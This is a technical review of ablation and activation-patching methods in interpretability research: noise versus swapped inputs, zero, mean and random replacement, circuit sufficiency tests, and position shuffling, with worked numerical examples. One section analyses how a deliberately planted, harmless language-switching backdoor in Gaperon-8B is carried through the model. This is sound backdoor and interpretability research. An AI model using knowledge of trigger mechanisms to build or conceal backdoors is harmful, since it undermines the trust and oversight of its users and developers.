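Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise does more than remove information, and they looked for evidence in the indirect object circuit. On clean prompts, head 0.10 detects that a name has occurred before, which should help the model. Under noise, restoring the head's clean output appeared to harm performance, as measured by probability or KL divergence. The noise also largely stopped the head from attending to the earlier occurrence. The head is in the first layer, so it receives the noisy embedding directly.

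They also found that the name-mover heads gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the right name on clean prompts. Under the swap, the two names exchanged roles but the pattern was otherwise the same. Under noise, the heads gave 0.26 to the right name and 0.21 to the other.

This even split alone is weak evidence that the mechanism is broken. The noise hides which name occurs twice, and without that information an intact circuit would also have no basis for favoring either name.

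In a more informative test, Zhang and Nanda restored the clean values of the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. They measured the logit difference on a scale where the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1. Restoring the heads brought it back to 1.04 under the swap but only to 0.49 under noise, where the name movers' attention also stayed abnormal. If noise had only removed the information that these heads supply, restoring them should have repaired the answer, so noise must also have changed something else that the name movers receive. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, and it comes from one circuit in a small model.

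Zhang and Nanda nevertheless recommend a swap whenever possible, and noise where no similar word exists or the tokens don't line up. They write that noise could "conceivably" give illusory results. Later papers sometimes overstate this claim. For example, *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) states that Zhang and Nanda demonstrated illusory results.

Golovanevsky and colleagues compared noise with real images in BLIP and LLaVA, two models that answer questions about pictures. They paired images that differ in one respect, such as a puppy and a goat lying on grass. The early and middle MLP layers restored the right answer after an image swap, but only the last layer did after noise. The pattern was reversed in GPT-2 XL, where noise made the middle layers look more important. Noise therefore doesn't seem to bias the results towards any particular depth.

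Golovanevsky and colleagues prefer the swap partly because earlier research also found that middle layers matter, but the research they cite includes work by Meng and colleagues, who used noise. Stronger support for the swap comes from images edited by a generative model, which gave results similar to those from the natural pairs.

### A trigger that switches languages

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, from May 2026, repeats the comparison on Gaperon-8B, a larger and more recent model with 8 billion parameters. During training, the model's developers planted a harmless backdoor that makes it switch from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. Researchers therefore know what causes the switch, but not how the model carries it out.

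The researchers first replaced the trigger's embeddings with Gaussian noise, whereas causal tracing adds noise to the existing embeddings. In 6 of 10 test cases, the model then produced degenerate text, such as repeated characters, code fragments and HTML tags. They therefore repeated their main measurements on 30 prompts, this time replacing the trigger's embeddings with those of randomly chosen common words such as "the" and "of".

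The researchers measured the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens. They corrupted the trigger with either noise or neutral words, then restored the clean residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time. In layers 7, 15 and 31, the recovery percentages for the two corruptions were within about 3 points of each other. They were similarly close when the researchers restored the MLP in the last layer, which accounts for roughly 62 percent of the effect under noise. Overwriting the last position in a clean run removed the switch to French under either corruption.

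In layer 3, however, restoring the last position recovered 1 percent under noise and 47 percent under neutral words. The paper attributes the gap to attention heads in layers 4 to 7, which still have to combine information from the other trigger positions. Noise at those positions gives the heads meaningless input, while neutral words let them work well enough to pass on the restored signal.

The paper concludes that all its structural claims hold under either corruption. That is convincing for the last layer and the reliance on a single position, but less convincing for the claim that the signal forms mainly around layers 4 and 5. If restoring layer 3 already recovers almost half the effect, much of the signal may be present earlier than the noise results suggest.

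### What a recovery percentage depends on

The trigger study and Zhang and Nanda's logit-difference results both use a recovered share, which is the gain from restoring a component divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted scores. If noise does damage beyond removing the information under study, it widens this gap and can make a component look less important or more important. Suppose losing the information lowers a score from 60 to 20, and restoring one component brings it back to 40. The component recovers 20 of 40 points, or 50 percent. Now suppose noise does another 15 points of unrelated damage, lowering the corrupted score to 5. If restoring the component still adds 20 points, its share falls to 20/55, or 36 percent. If restoring it also undoes the unrelated damage, the score rises from 5 to 40 and the share is 35/55, or 64 percent.

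The trigger study raises this concern about noise and argues that it inflates every recovery percentage. But in its own measurements, the gap between the intact and corrupted runs is narrower under noise. The median logit difference was 5.5 with the intact trigger, −0.9 under noise and −2.4 under neutral words, so the gaps are about 6.4 and 7.9. A component that adds 2 would recover 31 percent under noise and 25 percent under neutral words. Noise would still inflate the percentage, but the cause would be the corrupted model's weaker preference for English. This six-point difference is far too small to explain the result in layer 3.

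Very small denominators cause larger distortions. For arithmetic in GPT-J, Zhang and Nanda tried a metric from earlier work that divides by the right answer's probability in the corrupted run. This probability was often tiny under the swap, and the metric produced an extremely sharp peak. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which traces how the presentation of a claim affects a model's numerical estimate, has the same problem when noise barely changes the estimate, so it caps the most extreme values at the 5th and 95th percentiles. Reporting the clean, corrupted and restored scores along with the percentage would let readers judge the distortion.

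### Recent models

Researchers still use the noise level of the original causal tracing experiments. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B. Each layer of these models has many small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Lu and colleagues restored layers at the last token of the prompt. In Qwen3, layer 44 of 48 had the largest effect, and a single expert accounted for about half of it. In Mixtral, the expert they selected had less effect than other active experts in its layer, but the pair of experts that the model had used together had more effect than other pairs.

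Lu and colleagues report that the pattern held at other noise scales, but they used only one noise draw per prompt and didn't compare noise with a swap. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also uses noise and locates factual recall in early MLP layers in four models, including some that fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one. This agreement suggests that noise gives repeatable results, but it doesn't show that swapping in a real value would point to the same layers.

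Zhang and Nanda tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, and only by restoring clean activations in a corrupted run. They didn't test writing corrupted activations into a clean run, so their results don't show whether noise and swaps also identify different components as necessary.

Their comparison also doesn't separate three possible causes of the disagreement. Noise may push activations off-distribution, it may remove more information than a swap does, and it may spread probability over many answers where a swap concentrates it on one wrong answer. Replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with a random, unrelated name of the same length would help separate these causes, because it removes about as much information as noise and does little to favor Rome, but uses ordinary embeddings. If the middle-layer peak stayed high with such names, off-distribution activations could not be the main cause.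 If the peak disappeared, they would be the most likely cause.

The trigger study's use of neutral words comes close to a direct comparison of noise with real values. Noise and real words gave very different results only in layer 3, where later heads still had to read the corrupted positions.

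## Does the replacement value decide whether a circuit counts as sufficient?

The same circuit can look partly sufficient or almost useless depending on the replacement value. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Mark Oskin kept a circuit intact and replaced the activations in the rest of a language model. The model still made its original prediction in 33 percent of cases with zeros, but in only 3 percent with activations from other inputs. The result also depends on which inputs those activations come from.

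### What the pool has in common

Random replacement uses activations recorded on a pool of other inputs. For each test prompt, the experimenter picks one of these inputs as the donor.

Whatever is constant across the pool survives, because every donor supplies it again. Let μ_all be a component's average activation over ordinary text, and μ_task its average over prompts for one task. On a prompt x from that task, the activation is

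A(x) = μ_all + (μ_task − μ_all) + (A(x) − μ_task).

The second term contains what the task's prompts have in common. In the indirect object task, that could include the information that a name comes next. Donors from ordinary text usually lack this information, so the replacement destroys the second and third terms. Replacement with a donor from the same task preserves the second term and changes only the third.

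| Pool | What the donor shares with the test prompt | What a drop in performance can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Any text | What all text has in common | Dependence on the task or on the particular prompt |
| Other prompts for the same task | The kind of task and its usual wording | Dependence on what distinguishes one prompt from another |
| The same task, copied position by position | Also what is typical of each position | Dependence on what varies at that position |
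| A matched counterfactual | Everything but one detail | Dependence on that detail |

Drawing replacement activations from a narrow pool of inputs usually makes a component look less necessary, because the replacement removes less information. It can also make a circuit look more sufficient, because the overwritten components outside the circuit still carry whatever the inputs in the pool have in common.

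Miller and colleagues showed the effect in a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew exactly, because a compiler had written its weights. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head in the second layer, matters only because it supplies the head with the current position. This information is the same at a given position in every input, so random replacement preserves it. Zeroing removes it, so the circuit needs to include the connection only when the test uses zeroing.

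Conmy and colleagues (2023) had earlier used this model to test three automatic methods for finding circuits. The methods relied on random replacement or approximations to it, but the paper compared their results with the circuit required under zeroing, and none recovered it fully. Miller and colleagues instead compared the results with the circuit required under random replacement. They also adapted two of the methods to test individual connections, as the third already did. All three then recovered that circuit perfectly.

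### How many donors?

A donor prompt also causes spoofing, because its activations carry details of their own. If a model must name a football player's sport and the donor prompt is about the baseball player Babe Ruth, the replacement pushes the model towards baseball. An average activation over players of many sports would be more likely to leave the model undecided.

The strength of this push varies from donor to donor, so one draw gives little information about any one prompt. If the model still gives the right answer with about half of the possible donors, estimating that share to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 96 draws, since (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.10)² ≈ 96.

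An average over many prompts doesn't need so many draws per prompt. With N prompts and n independent donors for each, the variance of the average result is

(B + W/n) / N,

where B is the variance between prompts and W is the variance between donors for the same prompt. If the experimenter can afford a fixed number of runs, N · n, this is smallest at n = 1. It is better to test more prompts with one fresh donor each than to test fewer prompts with several donors. Anyone comparing two circuits should also give both the same prompts and donors, so that the draw can't favour one of them.

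Even with one result per prompt, a small sample can reverse a conclusion. Oskin built a circuit by tracing what drives a prediction back through the network, and compared it with an equally large set of the strongest direct contributors. On 28 predictions, keeping only the traced circuit preserved 54 percent of them, and keeping only the direct contributors preserved 32 percent. On 150 predictions, the figures were 60 and 65 percent. For a share near one half, the 95 percent interval is about ±19 points with 28 predictions and ±8 with 150.

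Averaging the results of many random replacements can give a different answer from running the model once with the average activation. If f(a) is the result with replacement a, random replacement estimates the average of f(a), while mean replacement computes f at the average a. The two are equal if f is linear, but a network's later layers usually are not.

A mean over only a few prompts falls between the two methods, because the average of k independent activations still has 1/k of the variance of a single one. Wang and colleagues used about seven prompts per sentence template for their indirect object means, so those means would typically deviate from the true mean by 1/√7, or 38 percent, as much as a single activation does. When Miller and colleagues increased the number of prompts in the mean, the circuit's score rose steadily, likely because small averages are still biased toward the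 particular names in their prompts.

When a test overwrites many components, the experimenter must also decide whether they all share one donor. Suppose 30 components each add 0.5 to the logit of their donor's sport, and three sports are equally common in the pool. If the components share a donor, that donor's sport gains 15. If each component has its own donor, every sport gains about 5, with a standard deviation of 1.3. The contributions from separate donors largely cancel out, but using separate donors also creates combinations of activations that the model would never normally produce.

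### Three published circuits

Miller and colleagues tested how much the scores of published circuits depend on such choices. They surveyed seven earlier studies and found that no two used exactly the same method. They then ran new keep-only tests on three of the circuits.

Wang and colleagues reported that their indirect object circuit kept 87 percent of the full model's logit difference when they replaced the activations of heads outside it with means. Miller and colleagues found that random replacement gave systematically lower scores than mean replacement. The difference was statistically significant when they overwrote whole heads (p = 0.00001), but not when they overwrote individual connections.

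The choice between overwriting heads and overwriting connections had a larger effect. Overwriting only the heads outside the circuit leaves all connections between the heads inside it intact, including those missing from the circuit's published description. Overwriting connections removes these too, so it tests the description more exactly, but it raised the median score to well over 100 percent. The isolated circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did, so the omitted connections must have been weakening that preference on balance. A circuit that scores above 100 percent therefore fails to reproduce the model, even though it gets the answer right.

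Scores also vary widely between prompts, which the average doesn't show. The middle half of the scores could span 50 percentage points, and some scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores become this extreme when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. Suppose the full model has differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 98 percent, but averaging the two percentages, 75 and 1,000, gives 538 percent. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which gives the lower score on their task as well.

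The second circuit completes parameter names in Python documentation, in a small model with four attention layers and no MLPs. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) tested it with random replacement on whole heads. Miller and colleagues overwrote connections instead, and the circuit gave the right answer much more often when they used means than when they used random replacement. If Heimersheim and Janiak had tested connections, they might therefore have trusted their circuit more or less than they did, depending on the replacement.

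The third comes from Nanda and colleagues (2023), who studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. They scored the model by the percentage of athletes for whom it ranked the right sport above the other two. When every component was set to its mean, the model scored about 33 percent, which is chance. When every component was randomly replaced, it scored 0 percent, because the donor always played a different sport. The circuit scored far above 0 percent when means were used for the rest of the network, but 0 percent when random replacements were used instead.

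The score of zero is below chance because of how Miller and colleagues built the donor pool. If they had drawn donors equally from all three sports, a third would have played the right sport. A fully overwritten model that copied the donor's answer would then have scored about 33 percent, the same as when activations are replaced with means.

The two replacements also set different thresholds. Suppose the circuit gives the right sport a lead of c, and the donor's activations give the wrong sport a lead of d. If the mean favours no sport, the circuit succeeds under mean replacement whenever c is above zero. Under random replacement, it succeeds only if c is greater than d. The zero result under random replacement therefore shows that the circuit couldn't outweigh the false information from the rest of the network, but the circuit may still provide useful information.

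Miller and colleagues similarly allow that Nanda and colleagues, who wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, didn't need a circuit that could produce the answer alone. In an online discussion of the results, Miller and colleagues added that removing the sports circuit destroyed performance under both replacements. For this circuit, the choice between mean and random replacement changed the result of keeping only the circuit, but not the conclusion from removing it.

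### Does a clear question settle the choice?

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't determine a best circuit until the researcher also specifies the replacement and the metric. One reader objected in the online discussion that there is a correct ablation once the question is clearly stated. The reader would use zeroing to study how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch, and random replacement to study how the model typically behaves over a chosen distribution, with the mean as an approximation that takes less compute.

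Miller and colleagues agreed that the question determines the ablation, and said this was what they had meant by "the ablation determines the task". They disagreed about the mean, replying that random replacement takes no more compute per run and that a researcher might prefer the mean because a single donor pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. The reader then explained that he had meant averaging the results over all possible donors, which does take more compute.

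Miller and colleagues' paper recommends zeroing to find an indirect object circuit that includes the decision to output a name, and the mean to find one that leaves this decision out. In the discussion, another reader pointed out that a mean over general web text should work as well as zeroing for the first purpose, and Miller and colleagues accepted the correction. The text used to compute the mean matters more in this example than the choice between zero and a mean, because a mean over general web text wouldn't supply the information that a name comes next, so the circuit would have to produce it.

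A clear question narrows the choice of replacement value, but asking whether a circuit would work if built from scratch doesn't automatically call for zeroing, because a network that contains only the circuit can still include fixed constants. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, made such networks by deleting components from GPT-2 small. Working from the last layer to the first, they overwrote one component at a time and permanently deleted it if the KL divergence from the original model rose by less than a set threshold. When they overwrote components with mean activations, they replaced each deleted component with a constant.

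One of their tasks was to predict the third letter of an acronym, such as the O in "The Chief Executive Officer (CEO)". Using zeros as replacement values, they could make the model up to 20 percent smaller before accuracy collapsed. Using means, a model 33 percent smaller, with only two attention heads and all its MLP blocks, got every test prompt right. The means came from prompts for the same task, so they could supply anything that acronym prompts have in common, such as a general preference for capital letters.

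A smaller network that succeeds with these constants doesn't necessarily contain the whole mechanism of the original. García-Carrasco and colleagues made the model 83 percent smaller, and it still got 99.8 percent of prompts right on the Greater-Than task, which asks for a later year. But it kept only a quarter of the attention heads in the circuit that researchers had identified by hand. Some of the missing heads may contribute very little, and a constant may be able to approximate the output of others.

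### Removing a circuit and keeping only the circuit

Oskin applied the same three replacements to a circuit in both kinds of test. He trained the model himself, using the GPT-2 small architecture. He counted each MLP neuron and each number in an attention head's output as a separate component, and selected those that contributed most to a prediction.

| Replacement | Prediction changes when the circuit is removed | Prediction survives when only the circuit is kept |
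|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Mean | 74% | 5% |
| Random replacement | 75% | 3% |

Results differed by at most 7 points across replacement values when the circuit was removed, but by up to 30 points when only the circuit was kept. With means or random replacement, the circuit would seem necessary but almost never sufficient, whereas with zeros it would seem sufficient for a third of the predictions.

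Zeroing was the most lenient replacement in Oskin's test but the harshest on García-Carrasco and colleagues' acronym task. The results don't contradict each other, because Oskin tested one fixed circuit under all three replacements, while García-Carrasco and colleagues selected a different set of components for each replacement and tested each set under the replacement used to select it.

Oskin's explanation is that much of a network pushes against its own prediction. In his model, the total push against the predicted token is about 20 times the net push in its favour. Zeroing everything outside the circuit also removes this opposition, so the token's logit can be higher than in the intact model.

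An invented example reproduces the pattern. Suppose the right answer's lead over the strongest wrong answer is the sum of three contributions. The circuit adds 2 on this prompt but 0 on average. The other helpful components together add 2 on this prompt and 0 on average. The remaining components together subtract 3 on every prompt. The intact model's lead is therefore 2 + 2 − 3 = 1.

| Test | Lead with zeros | Lead with means |
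|---|---|---|
| Remove the circuit | 0 + 2 − 3 = −1 | 0 + 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Keep only the circuit | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 0 − 3 = −1 |

Replacing the circuit with either zeros or means loses the answer. Keeping the circuit and replacing everything else with zeros preserves the answer, with twice the lead it has in the intact model. Using means instead loses the answer, because the rest of the model opposes it in the same way on every prompt and the mean retains that opposition. If the opposition averaged out across prompts, the mean would remove it, as zeroing does. Comparing the predicted token's logit in the intact model with its logit under each replacement would test whether this explains the 28-point gap between zero and the mean.

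Oskin reports that eight components are enough to produce a prediction when he zeroes everything else at the same token position. Eight random components didn't produce the right token on any of 115 predictions, so the selected ones clearly matter. But he considers zeroing the replacement that makes a circuit look best, so the circuit might need to be larger if he replaced everything else there with means instead of zeros.

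Oskin also proposes checking, in any keep-only test, that survival rises as the experimenter keeps more components. In his model, it rose by 63 points as he went from keeping no components to keeping 2,048. If survival stayed flat, the experimenter would learn little about the circuit from a low score, because even a much larger circuit would fail.

### Why removing a circuit gives steadier results

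A keep-only test overwrites much more of the network than the removal of a small circuit does. Suppose each replacement value shifts the answer's lead by a small amount e. If the shifts all point in the same direction, overwriting 10 components shifts the lead by 10e and overwriting 1,000 shifts it by 1,000e. If the directions are random, the typical shift still grows from about 3e to 32e. A small difference between zero and the mean in each component can therefore determine the result of a keep-only test while having little effect on the removal of a small circuit. This helps explain why the optimised constants of Li and Janson improved the scores of isolated circuits so much.

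A keep-only test also changes activations inside the circuit, because most of the circuit's inputs come from overwritten components. Oskin points out that keeping only the components that contribute directly to a prediction replaces the activity that makes them respond. Removing a small circuit instead leaves the remaining components with mostly normal inputs, though some may change their behaviour in response to the damage.

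The two tests also have different success criteria. A removal test succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, so zeros, means and random replacement can cause different internal errors and still give the same result. A keep-only test requires one particular answer, so differences between those errors are more likely to affect the result. Measuring KL divergence instead of a changed prediction would make the differences between removals easier to see.

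Li and Subramani provide broader evidence that removal results are stable. They repeated their test with means on five models and six tasks, averaging over each task's counterfactual prompts separately at each position. Their circuits contained the components that ranked in the top 10 percent on at least half of the prompts. When they removed circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, the accuracy drops under the two replacements correlated at 0.97. For circuits of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on the method for finding the circuit.

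The very high correlation for heads and blocks may partly reflect the size of the damage. Using a method called EAP-IG, Li and Subramani found that the average circuit for an addition prompt in Gemma 2 2B contained 23.7 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. A model without most of its MLP blocks would probably fail at addition whatever replaced them. The correlation can also be high even if one replacement always causes more damage, because it measures whether the same circuits cause the larger drops under both replacements.

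The average size of the effect was similar too. Li and Subramani define necessity as the extra accuracy lost by removing the circuit instead of a matched random set, divided by the model's original accuracy. For the EAP-IG circuits of heads and blocks, average necessity was 0.56 when activations were replaced with zeros and 0.59 when they were replaced with means. The largest differences were in neuron circuits that a second method, RelP, found in two Llama models. Their necessity was 0.48 and 0.49 with zeros, but 0.39 and 0.36 with means.

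Their main conclusion held under both replacements. With zeros, removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit of heads and blocks lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. With means, the difference was 1.6 points. For neuron circuits, the difference was 29.4 points with zeros and 36.1 with means, so using means made these circuits look more specific to their tasks. The comparison covers only removal, so it doesn't show whether any of the circuits could do its task alone.

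### When the replacement shapes the search

The replacement also affects which components a search method selects. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train a ranking of components so that keeping the top-ranked ones preserves a model's behaviour. At each training step they choose a random circuit size and run the model with a weight between 0 and 1 for every component. A component with weight α passes on

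α · (its own output) + (1 − α) · (its output on a counterfactual prompt).

Gradient descent then adjusts the ranking. The effect of changing α, which mixes a component's outputs on the original and counterfactual prompts, is proportional to the difference between those outputs. If a component gives the same output on both prompts, keeping it can't improve the result, even if the task would be impossible without that output. If zeros replaced the counterfactual output, the difference would be the component's entire output, and a component with a large constant output could rank highly. The two replacements can therefore produce different rankings from the same prompts.

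Arora and colleagues evaluate their method on MIB, the benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, which also uses counterfactual replacement. For a circuit of the k top-ranked components, the score is

F(k) = (L(k) − L(0)) / (L(all) − L(0)),

where L is the logit difference between the right answer and the counterfactual prompt's answer. L(0) is its value when every component is replaced, and L(all) its value in the intact model. One of the benchmark's main measures averages F over circuit sizes, and a circuit that matched the model at every size would score about 1. The method scored 5.6 on the official leaderboard, where the runner-up scored 1.95.

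Scores this far above 1 mean the isolated circuits often favour the right answer much more strongly than the full model does. Components that normally oppose the right answer can cause this. Suppose helpful components add 5 to the logit difference and opposing ones subtract 2, for a total of 3. On a counterfactual prompt that swaps the two answers, the signs reverse and the total is −3. If the circuit keeps only the helpful components, the opposing ones take their counterfactual values and add 2. The logit difference becomes 7, and the score is (7 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 1.67. Leaving out part of the model's normal computation raises the score, much as zeroing the opposing components did in Oskin's test.

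Arora and colleagues note that the benchmark's average gives little weight to small circuits, and that very high scores at some circuit sizes can hide poor ones at others. They therefore added a measure, compactness, which counts how often the right answer outranks the counterfactual one and gives small circuits more weight. On this measure, the standard version of their method no longer scores best in every case. Integrated Gradients, an older method that estimates each component's effect from gradients, does slightly better for some kinds of component. Even with the replacement value unchanged, then, the method's lead on the benchmark depends partly on rewarding circuits that prefer the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

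## What does shuffling positions test?

Shuffling positions keeps all the vectors from one input and changes only which position holds each one, whereas zeros, noise and values from other inputs change the contents of the activations. If performance falls, later computation depended on which vector was at which position. If performance doesn't fall, the contents may still matter. For example, a network that adds up its vectors uses all of them but gets the same sum in any order.

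### When a shuffle cannot change the output

In some common designs the order of the vectors cannot affect the result. Suppose an attention head reads from several source positions, where position j has key k_j and value v_j, and the receiving position has query q. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the head's output is

Σ exp(q · k_j) · v_j / Σ exp(q · k_j),

where both sums run over j. If the pairs (k_j, v_j) change places, both sums stay the same. MLP blocks and layer normalisation process each position separately, so they produce the same vectors in the new order.

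Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications*, prove this for a whole transformer encoder, a stack of blocks without a causal mask (the rule that a position can read only itself and earlier positions). If the rows of Z are the vectors at each position and P is a permutation matrix, then

Enc(P Z) = P Enc(Z).

A function is permutation equivariant if shuffling its inputs shuffles its outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. The theorem still holds if the model adds position embeddings to the vectors before the shuffle, because each vector's embedding then moves with it.

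Suppose an experimenter shuffles the patch vectors of a vision transformer after the first block and leaves the [CLS] token in place. If the model adds position information only at the input, the final [CLS] vector stays the same, apart from rounding errors. Classification accuracy can't fall, even if the model relies heavily on the layout of the image, because later blocks can still get each patch's original location from its vector. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the vision encoder of InternVL3, a model that answers questions about images, adds its position embeddings only at the input. In such an encoder, permuting the registers within one image would also have no effect on the [CLS] or patch vectors. Parodi and colleagues instead swapped registers between images, which changes the registers' content.

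On tasks that use the patch vectors, a drop in score after shuffling can be misleading. In segmentation, the classifier's prediction for each patch is compared with the label at that location, so the score drops if the vectors are out of order, even when every vector is correct. In that case, reversing the permutation before the classifier restores the original score exactly.

The theorem holds only if the experimenter moves the entire residual stream at each position. Shuffling only one attention head's outputs adds them to the residual streams of other positions, which can change the network's output. The theorem also excludes operations on neighbourhoods, such as convolutions. In some blocks of Qwen2.5-VL's vision encoder, patches attend only to others in the same window, so a shuffle changes which patches can exchange information.

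Shuffling can similarly leave position information intact in language models. These models usually cache the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for every new token. Many use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so the match between a query and a key depends on the distance between them. If the model rotates keys before caching them, moving keys and values together within the cache leaves the attention outputs of later tokens unchanged, because each key keeps the angle of its old position.

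After the last attention layer, the next-token prediction depends only on the vector at the final position, so shuffling the earlier vectors doesn't change the prediction.

### What rotary encoding and the causal mask change

The order of the vectors affects the output if the model applies rotary encoding after the shuffle. Suppose a token at position 3 attends to two earlier vectors, A and B, whose values are 10 and 2. Without position information, their attention scores are 2 and 1. If we ignore the token's attention to itself, A gets a weight of e²/(e² + e) = 0.731, and the output is 0.731 × 10 + 0.269 × 2 = 7.85 in either order.

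Now suppose the layer rotates queries and keys by 60 degrees per position, and both keys pointed in the same direction as the query before rotation. Each score is then multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the rotated key and query, which is 0.5 for position 2 and −0.5 for position 1. With A at position 1 and B at position 2, the scores are −1 and 0.5, so A's weight falls to 0.182. If the experimenter swaps the vectors before the layer computes its keys, the scores become 1 and −0.5, and A's weight rises to 0.818.

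| Type of swap | Output before the swap | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| No position information in the layer | 7.85 | 7.85 |
| Rotary encoding, vectors swapped before the layer | 3.46 | 8.54 |
| Rotary encoding, cached keys and values swapped after rotation | 3.46 | 3.46 |

A causal mask conveys order even without rotary encoding, but the order can affect an unmoved final token only if at least two attention layers follow the shuffle. Suppose A has the value 10 and B has the value 2, and each attention layer replaces a position's value with the average of those it can read, leaving out the final token's own value. With A first, position 1 can read only itself and stays at 10, while position 2 becomes (10 + 2)/2 = 6. In the next layer, the final token averages 10 and 6 to get 8. With B first, it averages 2 and 6 to get 4. If only one attention layer followed the shuffle, the final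 token would average 10 and 2 in either order and get 6.

The same shuffle therefore tests different things in different language models. GPT-2 adds position embeddings once, at the input, so shuffled residual stream vectors keep their original position information, and the new order matters only through the causal mask. In a model with rotary encoding, every later layer treats a moved vector as belonging to its new position. The vector may still contain information about its old position, and this conflict can do harm of its own, a form of spoofing.

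### How strong is the shuffle?

A random permutation often leaves some vectors where they were. Each of n vectors has a 1/n chance of keeping its place, so on average one vector stays in place, regardless of n.

| Number of vectors | Average share left in place | Chance that none moves | Chance that all move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 4.2% | 37.5% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 0.14% | 36.8% |
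| 100 | 1% | practically 0 | 36.8% |

A derangement is a permutation that moves every item. An experimenter can get one by drawing random permutations until no vector keeps its place, which takes fewer than three draws on average. Using a derangement matters for the six latent tokens of a Coconut model but hardly at all for hundreds of image patches, because a random permutation leaves an average of one vector in place regardless of how many there are.

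A shuffle that moves every vector (a derangement) can still be a weak test. For example, shifting a row of 100 vectors one place to the right and moving the last one to the front preserves 98 of the 99 neighbouring pairs. Rotary encoding depends on distances between positions, so the model would receive nearly the same relative order as before. Several independent derangements give a better test than a single shift.

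The effect also depends on how much the vectors differ. If two vectors have the same length L and cosine similarity c, swapping them moves each by

L · √(2(1 − c)).

Swapping two vectors of equal length with cosine similarity c changes the vector at each position by √(2(1 − c)) times that length. The change is 100 percent of the length at c = 0.5, 45 percent at c = 0.9 and 14 percent at c = 0.99. Coconut's latent tokens tolerated 20 percent noise, which moved each of them by at least a fifth of its length. Shuffling nearly identical vectors could easily change the vector at each position by less than that.

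For a random permutation of n vectors with average cosine similarity c between pairs, the root-mean-square displacement is

L · √(2(1 − c)(1 − 1/n)).

If six vectors have equal length and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.99, a random shuffle changes the vector at each position by a root-mean-square distance of 13 percent of that length. Reporting this figure with the change in accuracy would show whether accuracy stayed the same because the network is insensitive to order or because the shuffle barely changed the activations.

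In the limiting case, all the vectors are the same, so shuffling them changes nothing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Replay Before You Reply* that this happens when Qwen2.5-VL receives a plain white image. Its vision encoder uses only rotary position encoding, which changes the attention weights but not the values being averaged. Identical patches therefore stay identical, and the language model receives many copies of one vector. Zhang and colleagues infer this from the architecture and didn't measure the vectors.

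### Shuffled visual tokens

The most direct experiment on shuffled activations used a vision-language model, which passes the output of a vision encoder to a language model as a sequence of visual tokens. In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly permuted the 576 visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5 7B just before they entered the language model, then had the model answer questions from four benchmarks.

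| Benchmark | Points lost | Accuracy after shuffling (%) | Accuracy before (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 2.74 | 58.62 | 61.36 |
| VQAv2 | 0.85 | 77.35 | 78.20 |
| CV-Bench 2D | 0.33 | 56.26 | 56.59 |
| POPE | 0.20 | 87.10 | 87.30 |

A random permutation of 576 tokens leaves about 0.2 percent of them in place, so the unmoved tokens can't explain the small losses. The language model also has a causal mask and rotary encoding, so token order could have affected its output. Qi and colleagues conclude that the model treats an image largely as a "bag of tokens", whose order has little influence.

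The benchmarks may require little knowledge of order. When Qi and colleagues retrained the model to use a single visual token per image, the largest loss on GQA, POPE and CV-Bench 2D was 8.5 percent. They acknowledge that these benchmarks may not test detailed spatial reasoning. Cui and colleagues report that in earlier work on LLaVA-1.5, shuffling barely changed accuracy on CV-Bench but sharply lowered it on a synthetic benchmark where the model could not use the meaning of the objects as a shortcut. The order of visual tokens can therefore matter for some questions.

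Qi and colleagues attribute the tolerance to the norms of visual token vectors, which are often 10 to 100 times as large as those of text tokens. They argue that this difference weakens the influence of position on attention. A simpler explanation is that the vision encoder has already encoded each patch's location in its vector, so shuffling the vectors doesn't erase that information.

Several experiments support the simpler explanation. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced visual tokens with those from a counterfactual image in which two coloured squares were in a different order. Replacing only the squares' tokens didn't reliably change the model's answer, but replacing the tokens of the surrounding background strips as well switched it to the answer for the counterfactual image. Information about the squares' order was therefore spread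 over many visual tokens, including background ones, before the language model processed them.

Cui and colleagues tested the effect of position in the vision encoder and in the language model separately. They kept the pixels fixed and mirrored the position codes inside the vision encoder, so that each patch received the column number it would have in a flipped image. On left–right questions from CV-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3-2B then gave the same answer as they did for an actually flipped image in 84.3 to 93.2 percent of cases. Mirroring the column numbers in the language model instead changed at most 2.8 percent of the left–right answers that had been right for both the original and the flipped image. Reordering the visual tokens in the language model had no more effect than a control that reordered them along the other axis.

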